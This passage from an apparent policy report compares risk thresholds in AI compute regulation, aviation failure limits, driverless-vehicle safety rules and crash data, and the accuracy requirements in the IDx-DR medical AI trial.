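| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | $500 million revenue in the previous year | Legislature, with official advice each year from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | As in California | Legislature, with official reports each year from 2028 |
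| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ | As in California | Legislature, with official reports each year from 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Over 10²⁶ | $50 million revenue and $1 billion AI spending over 36 months; top tier $5 billion and $10 billion | Commerce Department, upwards only |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ | Only for the duty to appoint a local representative | Government, by decree |

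Under the American laws, developers that meet the company-size test have more duties. A smaller company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations still has some basic ones, such as publishing a short report when it releases the model.

The legal effect of the compute figure also differs between the EU and American laws. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, passing the figure creates only a presumption of systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. The provider can also lose an exemption, because the European Commission (2025) excuses open-source models from some documentation duties only if they pose no systemic risk. In the American laws, the figure is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a developer can't avoid the rules by showing that its model is harmless, and the rules don't cover a dangerous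 model below the figure.

That definition has another gap. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), reproduced in the AGORA database of AI legislation, counts a model as a frontier model only if it has broad training data and general outputs. A specialised model for designing proteins or viruses therefore seems to fall outside the law, however much compute was used to train it. Biden's order had a separate threshold for such models, but none of the three states adopted it.

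### How well compute predicts danger

The main objection to compute thresholds is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that high-risk systems may need less compute than people once believed. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes the view that many models have probably passed the EU threshold, while DeepSeek reached the frontier with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, an ability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁵ after just over two years.

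Distillation, training a small model on the output of a large one, can also bring a capable model under the threshold. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of the EU figure. Under the preamble to the AI Act, compute used to generate synthetic training data counts toward the total. But even if a 400-billion-parameter model generated all of those tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, that would add only 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the total would still be below the threshold. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed defined "knowledge distillation", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, but the amended act doesn't mention it.

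Training thresholds also leave out the compute a model uses when it answers. Many models do better if they can reason at length or make several attempts. If the 100-billion-parameter model above made 1,000 attempts at a problem, at 10,000 tokens each, it would use about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a four-millionth of its training compute. The user might get a much better answer, but the model's legal status would not change. The American laws do count the compute used in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers teach models to reason at length.

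Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, is harder to regulate because a different company may do it. The American laws add the compute used for later modifications to the original run's total, but California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. A company that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and uses a tiny fraction of that compute to remove its safeguards doesn't seem to qualify as a frontier developer. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York also excludes companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them.

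In the EU, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For the same model, that would be about 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company can't find out the original figure for a model with systemic risk, the cutoff is a third of the EU threshold for such models, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute than either figure.

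A company could also stop training just below the threshold. The 100-billion-parameter model would stay under the EU threshold if trained on 16.6 trillion tokens and cross it at 16.8 trillion, and no user would notice the difference. The incentive to stay below depends on what the rule requires above the threshold. Publishing a safety document is cheap for a company that spends $100 million on a training run, but a licence requirement or a ban would give it a much stronger reason to stop.

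### Why lawmakers still use it

One large advantage of compute is that a developer knows it before training begins. Nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists, and by then employees may already be using it or thieves may have copied it. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets the first two criteria well and the third tolerably, since an outsider who knows how many chips a company used, and for how long, can roughly estimate it.

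A model's training compute is also hard to dispute unless it is close to the threshold. The two engineers who disagreed about 9 × 10²⁴ could not have argued that a model trained with 10²⁶ operations used only 10²⁵. Test scores are easier to dispute because they depend on the choice of test and on how hard the testers try to bring out a model's abilities.

These are good reasons to use compute as a first filter, but the objection about distillation still stands. Catching a harmless model creates some unnecessary paperwork for its developer, but if the filter misses a dangerous one, nobody outside the company might look at it. A compute threshold therefore needs a second test for models below it. Unlike the EU, the American state laws don't have one.

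### Revenue and spending

The size tests spare small companies the cost of compliance. Revenue is easy to audit, and the state laws include the revenue of affiliates, so a large company can't avoid the test by putting its AI work in a subsidiary. But a company's revenue has little to do with how dangerous its models are.

Earlier bills used the cost of training instead. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, covered models above 10²⁶ FLOP only if the compute cost more than $100 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's original act had the same two conditions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. A cost condition exempts larger training runs as computing gets cheaper. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $139 million. If the rent falls to $1.40,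 the same run costs about $97 million, and the rule no longer covers the model.

New York replaced its compute-based definition of large developers with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The main federal proposal used the $500 million revenue figure in a June 2026 draft, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported, but the July version, the FRONTIER Act, relied mostly on AI spending. Co-sponsor Scott Franklin argues that this approach targets the few companies building the most powerful models and leaves start-ups alone, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Obernolte's office.

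The two tests can give opposite results. A software company that earns $600 million a year and spends $150 million a year on AI, enough for one large training run, is a large developer in California but not under the federal bill, because it spends only $450 million on AI in 36 months. A laboratory that earns $100 million a year and spends $2 billion on AI is a large developer under the bill but not in California.

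Neither test covers a laboratory that spends billions of its investors' money but sells nothing, because the federal bill requires some revenue as well as the spending. Such a company might keep a very capable model for its own use, and would then avoid the fuller duties under either law. Congress could close this gap by dropping the revenue condition.

### Users and designation

The number of users is a reasonable guide to harms that grow with reach, such as bad medical advice from a popular chatbot. One of South Korea's tests for whether a foreign company must appoint a local representative is an average of a million Korean users a day. The number of users is a poor guide to catastrophic misuse, since a single user may be enough to cause it. It is also known only after release, and nobody can reliably count the users of a model that people download and run themselves.

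The European Commission can use user numbers when it designates models that fall below the compute threshold. Under Annex XIII of the AI Act, which lists the criteria, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission also cites a model's access to tools and evaluations of what it can do. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

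Of these methods, only designation could catch a distilled or unusually efficient model based on its capabilities. But it depends on the Commission finding out about the model and having the staff to assess it, and a developer can't know in advance whether a model will be designated. The Commission doesn't seem to be in a hurry to develop the method. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* reported on an internal note that prioritized a review of the compute threshold and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk.

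### Keeping the figures up to date

Both compute figures date from 2023, and more models pass them each year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The EU threshold is ten times lower, and calls to revise it have come sooner. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. Specialists who had helped to draft the EU's code of practice also supported one, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). Bertuzzi (2026) found that in April 2026, with tens more models about to pass 10²⁵, the Commission had still not committed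 to a change.

The Commission could make the change in either direction without a new law, while American state officials can only recommend changes to their legislatures. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would review the figures at least every two years but could only raise them. The department would have to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and take account of more efficient algorithms, which are a reason to lower the compute figure, but the bill doesn't allow it to do so.

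Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. The Commission wants its threshold to single out the most advanced models, and California's officials must keep theirs at the frontier. Both thresholds therefore have to rise as the leading models grow, so that regulators can concentrate on the abilities they understand least. A threshold meant to catch a dangerous ability should instead fall as that ability takes less compute to reach. If a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 could help someone make a biological weapon, a 2028 model with the same ability would not be safer just because it took a tenth of the compute. Better defences might justify exempting the later model, but a regulator would have to check that they exist. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic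 risk and require another law.

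## Failure and accident limits for aircraft and road vehicles

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours is among the strictest in engineering. Regulators of driverless vehicles have mostly avoided such figures and instead compare the vehicle with a human driver. This comparison is easier to explain to the public but much harder to check.

### Where one in a billion comes from

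*AMJ 25.1309*, an older European guidance document, based the limit on accident records. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faults in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. New designs were expected to do no worse, so all system failures together could cause at most one serious accident per ten million flight-hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.

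Nobody could check that total without analysing every system on the aircraft numerically. The regulators therefore assumed, "arbitrarily" by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could prevent it from flying on and landing safely. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, whatever combination of faults produces it. Equal shares of the total give the limit for each one:

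10⁻⁶ accidents per hour × 1/10 due to systems ÷ 100 failure conditions = 10⁻⁹ per hour

The International Federation of Airworthiness gives a slightly different account, in which systems caused four accidents per ten million hours and the authorities chose a target of one because they wanted flying to become safer. The two accounts reach the same limit but disagree about whether the authorities accepted the existing level of safety or demanded a fourfold improvement. In both, the last step assumes that an aircraft has 100 such failure conditions, a round number that nobody had verified by counting. If an aircraft had 500, each exactly at its limit, the total would be five times the target.

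A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 9 per cent chance of happening at least once in that time. This fits what the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants, which is convincing evidence that nobody should expect the failure during the service life of the design.

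### How severity sets the limit

Most functions on an aircraft don't need to be this reliable. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for manufacturers, links the limit for each failure condition to the harm it would do:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Distress and possibly injuries, much smaller safety margins | About 10⁻⁵ |
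| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, normally the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

Engineers classify failures early in the design by considering what would happen if each function stopped working or worked incorrectly. The same instrument can fall into two classes depending on how it fails. A blank altitude display is a nuisance if the crew has another one, but a display that shows a believable wrong altitude could lead the crew to fly into a hill.

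If a failure is put in too mild a class, its limit will be too loose, as happened with Boeing's 737 MAX. Its MCAS software could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had classed an unintended activation as major because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. That class allows a failure rate 10,000 times higher than the catastrophic class, and it permits a design that depends on one sensor. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Congress then told the FAA to have manufacturers document their assumptions about pilots' response times, and the 2024 guide carries out that instruction.

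The FAA also bars manufacturers from making a risk look smaller by averaging it over hours when the failure wouldn't matter. If a failure matters only during landing, its rate must meet the limit during landing, with no cruising time included in the average.

The figures are guidelines, and a calculated rate of up to three times the limit may still pass in the two most severe classes. A rate below the limit is "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance, because the calculation depends on assumptions about parts, maintenance and people. The FAA considers it infeasible at present to calculate how often crews or mechanics make mistakes. It therefore also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and a low calculated rate does not excuse a design from this rule except in a few narrow cases.

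### Failures that happen together

Designers reach 10⁻⁹ by combining parts that are individually much less reliable. Take an invented vision system that guides an aircraft to the runway in fog. It gives a dangerously wrong position once in 100,000 hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. A separate monitor checks the position and tells the crew to climb away if it is wrong. The monitor misses the error once in 10,000 times. If the two fail independently, the rate of undetected errors is

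10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹ per hour

and the design just meets the limit.

Now suppose that 1 per cent of the vision failures also disable the monitor, perhaps because both lose power. The monitor can't catch those, so the rate becomes

10⁻⁵ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 10⁻⁷ per hour

which is a hundred times too high. A better monitor would hardly help. Even one that never missed an error while working would leave the rate at 10⁻⁷, since the shared failures now cause nearly all the risk. To stay within the FAA's factor of three, no more than about 2 in 10,000 vision failures could disable the monitor as well.

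Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The FAA's examples include overheating, loss of power, a sensor that feeds several systems, and errors in requirements or design. The FAA treats any set of failures that the manufacturer can't show to be independent as one failure. If the vision system's failures were treated this way, the system would also break the rule against single failures, however rare the shared fault was.

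The monitor may also have broken long before anyone needs it. If it breaks silently once in 100,000 hours and the aircraft tests it every ten hours, the chance that it is already broken never exceeds about 1 in 10,000. If the aircraft tests it only every 1,000 hours, the chance can reach 1 in 100. The FAA wants designers to remove hidden failures where possible and otherwise to shorten the time between checks.

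Independence is especially hard to show for machine learning. Two neural networks trained on similar pictures may misread the same wet runway at the same moment, even if they run on separate computers with separate power supplies. Engineers could count how often both networks err on the same picture, but they would need to observe many thousands of errors to show that the overlap is below 2 in 10,000. A monitor that used radio signals instead of a camera would be a better choice, because fog, glare and unusual runway paint are much less likely to fool both the monitor and a camera-based network.

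### Machine learning under the aviation limits

The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. They respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers AI that assists people or works together with them, but not systems that would act without a person. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt the general framework to each branch of aviation.

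EASA keeps the old limits by restricting what the software may do. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes an EASA statement that the agency is "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems" and preventing continuous learning in safety-related ones. In the terms of the FAA's table, limiting criticality keeps machine learning out of the functions with the strictest limits until engineers know how to show that it meets them. The ban on continuous learning is justified because software that keeps learning can change after its failure rate is measured, which makes the measurement a poor guide to later failures.

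This policy is cautious, but the alternative is to accept numbers that nobody can support. Engineers cannot derive a failure rate for software from records of wear, as they can for a pump. Software fails when it handles a situation wrongly, and every copy fails in the same way. For complex systems that nobody can test exhaustively, the FAA relies largely on a disciplined development process, and it requires more discipline where a failure would be worse.

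Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that AI regulators follow aviation's approach. A public authority would set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs it applies to, and a statistical test would then estimate whether the system stays below that probability. This separates the value judgement about acceptable risk from the measurement of that risk. The test covers random disturbances but not deliberate attacks, which are a large part of the danger from some AI systems.

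In support of the aviation model, Levy and Perl report that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under the industry's main standard. That record may cover little, since the 737 MAX's MCAS software worked as its requirements specified, but the requirements were wrong. An AI system could likewise meet a numerical limit on every failure its developer had defined and still do harm that nobody had defined as a failure.

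They also argue that no major AI framework puts a number on acceptable risk. This is true of the general laws they compare, but the EU does set one for driverless vehicles.

### A death rate for driverless vehicles

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles, gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. The limit appears in a footnote and is based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as more overall risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations. Amendments in March 2026 did not change the footnote.

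The road figure counts deaths, whereas aviation's similar limit for all systems together counts accidents that start with a fault in the aircraft. The footnote doesn't specify whether to include deaths for which another driver was to blame. This matters because driverless cars share the road with drunk and reckless people. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty robotaxi, and a person in one of the other cars died. A rate of deaths in crashes involving robotaxis would include that death, although the robotaxi could not have prevented it.

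NHTSA put the 2023 American road death rate at 1.26 per 100 million miles. At an assumed average speed of 30 miles per hour, that is about 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, nearly four times the EU figure. At 15 miles per hour, it would be less than twice the EU figure. A slow shuttle can therefore meet an hourly limit more easily than a motorway lorry that is equally dangerous per mile.

When a vehicle first goes on sale, the limit is hard to check against actual deaths. The EU allows up to 1,500 registrations a year of each type of driverless vehicle. If 1,500 vehicles each ran for 3,000 hours a year, a fleet exactly at the limit would cause 0.45 deaths a year, so having one death or none in the first year would not show whether the fleet was safe enough. The manufacturer has to use simulations, tests and less serious crashes to argue that the vehicle meets the limit, and the approval authority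 has to decide whether it believes the argument.

### Set manoeuvres

The same EU regulation therefore contains limits that an inspector can check quickly. A driverless vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who walks across its path in plain view and a cyclist who crosses at up to 15 km/h. It must not hit the vehicle ahead when that vehicle brakes as hard as it can.

Another test deals with a car that cuts in front. No vehicle can avoid every such crash, so the European Commission calculated how much warning a good system needs. The rule gives the system 0.1 seconds to react. The brakes then take 0.3 seconds to reach full force, which costs half that time, and slow the vehicle by 6 metres per second every second. If *v* is the speed at which the vehicle is closing on the other car, in metres per second, the time needed is

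v / (2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.3 / 2 seconds

At a closing speed of 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second), this comes to 1.64 seconds, or about 27 metres. If the other car cuts in with more time than that to spare, the driverless vehicle must avoid it. For a bus with standing passengers, the time rises to 3.63 seconds because the limit is based on braking gently enough that they don't fall over. This protects people inside the bus but somewhat increases the risk to people in front of it.

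A human driver could not pass the test. Elsewhere in the regulation, the Commission assumes that human drivers take 1.5 seconds to react. With that reaction time in the formula, a person would need 3.04 seconds.

The test for hidden pedestrians is much more lenient. If somebody steps out from behind an obstacle, the driverless vehicle only has to slow by 20 km/h before hitting them. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h could therefore pass even if it hit a child at 30 km/h. The American rule on automatic emergency braking will require an ordinary car in a similar test to stop without touching the child mannequin, so it is odd to require less of a vehicle that does all of its own driving.

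The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added tests for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The speed limit is 30 km/h, and the car must avoid colliding with anything in its direction of travel. The manufacturer specifies the smallest person the system can detect, and the tests use an object of that size. The approval authority sets the criteria for passing and can ask for additional scenarios, so it can reject a manufacturer that sets this minimum size too high.

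The EU regulation also requires manufacturers to identify further critical situations from the conditions in which the vehicle will operate, so that they don't prepare only for the set tests. The regulation has no table of speeds and distances for those situations, and the assessment again depends on arguments about what risk is reasonable.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make roads safer overall than they would be without such vehicles. In 2025, ministers planned to put the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

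The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for automated driving in June 2026, with support from the EU, Britain, Japan, China and the United States. An automated driving system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

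The rules come in two versions, because some countries approve vehicles before sale and others, including the United States, let manufacturers certify their own. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but the version for countries that approve vehicles before sale will take longer. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted six months later unless more than a fifth of them object, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

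The text has few numbers. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, found general requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision" and no quantitative performance limits. The manufacturer must instead write a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its stated use), run an audited safety management system, and report on the vehicle's performance on the road. Japan's representative told other governments that the drafts rely more on these duties than on strict tests, according to the session reports collected with UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

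The meaning of "competent and careful" largely depends on the manufacturer. UNECE's draft *ADS guidance and interpretation document* asks companies to explain how they apply the idea and does not treat any one method as better than the others. A company might compare its vehicles' crash rate with that of a selected group of drivers, run a model of a good driver through the same situations, or check that the vehicle behaves as a good driver would. Governments may adopt the guidance in March 2027, which could be after the regulation takes effect.

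Because of this flexibility, two companies could meet the same standard with different levels of safety, and an outsider might not be able to tell. A fixed test would make comparison easy but would cover only a tiny part of driving. The UN approach is probably right for approving new systems, provided that authorities publish enough of the safety cases for others to check which driver each company chose.

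A collision in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026 shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. A driverless taxi hit a child who ran into the road from behind a parked car near a primary school. Waymo, the taxi's operator, said that the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before impact, and that its model estimated an attentive human would have hit her at about 14. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough near a school at drop-off time. Waymo's model tested how a driver reacts to a hazard, but much of careful driving is anticipating hazards, and a careful driver might have been going at 10 miles per hour before the child appeared.

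### China and the United States

China is writing mandatory national rules for driverless vehicles. According to UNECE, China's representative told the UN working group in January 2026 that the rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions. China's industry ministry also published a draft mandatory standard in September 2025 for systems that assist a driver who remains responsible. If the final rules for driverless vehicles contain specific tests, Chinese manufacturers will have to present a safety case and pass those tests, much as they would in the EU.

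The United States has no federal safety standard for automated driving. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* asked for views on the UN draft, partly to inform possible US rules, but Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not copy the text. One obstacle is that federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective. The emergency braking rule meets this requirement by specifying speeds, distances and mannequins for its tests. The UN draft's "competent and careful" standard probably could not meet it without a similar test.

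So far, the clearest federal proposals would remove requirements. The Department of Transportation has proposed no longer requiring brake pedals in highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. The head of NHTSA said the agency would "absolutely" consider doing the same for steering wheels, according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026). These changes wouldn't necessarily make cars more dangerous, since a brake pedal has no use in a car without a driver. But the old rules assumed that a licensed human would drive, and federal law does not yet require a test of the software that replaces that person.

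The administration began to address this in July 2026. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that it was developing requirements for how driverless vehicles behave on the road. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace differing state rules with a federal framework. For now, American companies put driverless vehicles on the road under state permits, and the public judges them mostly by their crash records.

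### What the crash records show

Waymo's own researchers published the most detailed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Using reports that companies must file with NHTSA, they counted crashes over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, in cars with nobody at the wheel, and compared them with crashes by human drivers in similar vehicles on similar roads in the same places.

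Crashes that caused a serious injury or a death were 85 per cent less frequent than the human benchmark. The confidence interval, the range of true values that fits the data reasonably well, was wide (39 to 99 per cent) because there were very few such crashes. The reduction was 96 per cent (87 to 99 per cent) for the much more common crashes between vehicles at intersections in which anyone reported an injury. Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also less frequent, by a statistically significant amount.

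Insurance claims show a similar result. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), by a team from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, counted liability claims from 25.3 million driverless miles. There were two bodily injury claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers. If claims arise at random and the benchmark is exact, two claims are compatible with a reduction of between 72 and 99 per cent. The result also held against recent car models with modern safety equipment, a fairer comparison than one that includes old cars.

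There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile in the places where they operate. Waymo employees worked on both studies and Waymo supplied the mileage, so independent replication would be valuable. But the company would have had to hide many injuries to produce a difference this large, and crashes that hurt people tend to result in police reports and insurance claims.

Waymo's record over 56.7 million miles doesn't show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the American average, human drivers would cause about 0.7 deaths over that distance, too few for any comparison. Waymo's lower injury rate doesn't settle the question either, because injuries and deaths come from different kinds of crash. Low-speed collisions in cities injure many people and kill few, while deaths are more common at high speed, at night and among people without seat belts.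 The results also don't show how safe a competitor's cars are if they use different sensors and software, and they may not apply to Waymo's next software version or to a snowy city.

### Which driver, and whose safety

A reduction of 80 or 90 per cent in accidents would satisfy almost any human benchmark. The choice of benchmark matters for a system that is only slightly better than people, as a new entrant's might be.

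The average driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. About 30 per cent of American road deaths occur in crashes where a driver was over the usual alcohol limit. Without those crashes, and with almost the same mileage, the death rate would fall from 1.26 to about 0.88 per 100 million miles. A driverless system with a rate of 1.0 would be 21 per cent safer than the average driver but 14 per cent more dangerous than the average sober driver. Replacing all drivers with it would save lives, but a sober driver who switched to it would take a greater risk. This is a good reason for the British Act to cover both the individual vehicle and the roads as a whole.

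The choice of roads can distort the comparison just as much. Suppose people have one injury crash per million miles on motorways and four on city streets, and drive the same distance on both, for an average of 2.5. A driverless service that stays on the motorway and has two injury crashes per million miles would beat that average, despite crashing twice as often as human drivers on the same roads. Kusano and colleagues avoided this mistake by matching locations and types of road. Weather and time of day are harder to match, and an operator can improve its figures by not running its cars in storms.

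Rates per mile also don't account for extra miles, such as those a robotaxi drives empty. If a robotaxi is half as dangerous per mile as a private car but has a passenger on board for only six of every ten miles, its risk per passenger-mile is 0.5 × 10/6, or 83 per cent of the private car's, so the empty miles cancel most of the safety benefit.

Total road deaths can fall while deaths among one group of road users rise. In a hypothetical city with 100 road deaths a year, 20 of them pedestrians, driverless cars might cut total deaths by 40 per cent, to 60, while pedestrian deaths rose by 50 per cent, to 30. The EU's definition of unreasonable risk refers to the "overall level of risk" for occupants and other road users, so this result might well pass. The regulation does forbid a system to prioritise the lives of occupants over those of people outside the vehicle, but that rule governs software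 design, not casualty figures. Kusano and colleagues checked for this problem by analysing 11 types of crash separately and found no significant increase in any of them. The rarer types had only a handful of crashes, however, so the analysis could easily have missed a real increase.

Automated vehicles can cause new kinds of harm, and a comparison with human crashes may have no category for them. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Very few people would drive on after hitting somebody without first checking where she was. A crash database records one injury, the same as if the robotaxi had stayed where it was.

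Crash data don't capture other failures, such as illegally passing a school bus or stopping where the car blocks an ambulance. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted about 20 times in the autumn of 2025 when Waymo cars illegally passed a stopped school bus, and Waymo recalled the software. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes public scrutiny of driverless cars in that city after traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during a power cut.

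The power cut is the road equivalent of a common-cause failure. Human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time, but driverless cars that run the same software can all fail in the same minute, and a faulty update could make thousands of them more dangerous overnight. Such an event might barely change an annual average. The FAA deals with a similar problem by refusing to average a landing risk over the whole flight. Road regulators could similarly limit how many vehicles in a fleet one fault may disable or mislead at once.

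Separate limits for pedestrians, cyclists and passengers would be harder to apply, because each group has fewer crashes, which makes the confidence intervals wider. A regulator could start by requiring operators to publish results for each group and explain any increase, then use these figures to set limits once fleets have driven enough miles. Traffic violations and blocked roads are already common enough to count.

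## Accuracy requirements for medical AI

The accuracy of a diagnostic test is much easier to check than the death rate of a driverless car. Before selling the test, the manufacturer can try it on a few hundred patients, have experts examine the same people with a better method, and count the errors. Medical regulators can therefore define acceptable risk as minimum accuracy scores. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did this for IDx-DR, a test for diabetic eye disease. In 2018 IDx-DR became the first AI system that the FDA allowed to diagnose a disease without a doctor interpreting the images.

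IDx-DR is software that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness and responds best to early treatment. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both of the patient's eyes, and within seconds the software reports whether the disease is more than mild. If it is, the clinic should refer the patient to an eye specialist.

### Missed cases and false alarms

A test's sensitivity is the percentage of people with the disease who test positive, so a less sensitive test misses more cases. Its specificity is the percentage of people without the disease who test negative, so a less specific test gives more false alarms.

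A regulator has to limit both missed cases and false alarms, because a test that flagged everybody would have perfect sensitivity and be useless. A requirement for overall accuracy can't replace these two limits, because if 5 per cent of patients have a disease, a test that never flagged anyone would be right 95 per cent of the time. Diagnostic software typically calculates a score for each patient, and the manufacturer can trade one error for the other by choosing the cut-off above which the score counts as disease. A lower cut-off finds more cases but causes more false alarms.

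The right balance between sensitivity and specificity depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how common the disease is. Suppose a regulator considers a missed case ten times as bad as a false alarm, and a lower cut-off would raise a program's sensitivity from 87 to 92 per cent but reduce its specificity from 91 to 80 per cent. If 2,000 of 10,000 patients have the disease, the lower cut-off prevents 100 missed cases and adds 880 false alarms. That is worthwhile, because the regulator would accept up to 1,000 false alarms to prevent 100 missed cases. If only 500 have the disease, the lower cut-off prevents 25 missed cases and adds 1,045 false alarms, more than the 250 the regulator would accept.

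### What the IDx-DR trial had to show

The FDA's decision relied on a trial that Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues describe in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care practices. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye operated the system after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures and a scan of each retina. Expert readers graded these images without knowing the software's result. The manufacturer paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and kept the results from the company until the trial ended.

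In all, 819 participants had both a result from the software and a grading from the experts:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 85% | 82.5% |
| Level the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Correct results | 173 of 198 people with the disease | 556 of 621 people without it |
| Estimate after statistical adjustment | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8–91.2% | 88.3–92.7% |

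Abràmoff and colleagues' statistical plan defined success as ruling out a sensitivity below 75 per cent and a specificity below 77.5 per cent, so the lower ends of the confidence intervals had to exceed only those figures. Their paper presents higher figures, 85 per cent for sensitivity and 82.5 per cent for specificity, as the minimums. The system's estimates exceeded both, but the 85 per cent was the sensitivity they assumed when calculating how many patients to recruit.

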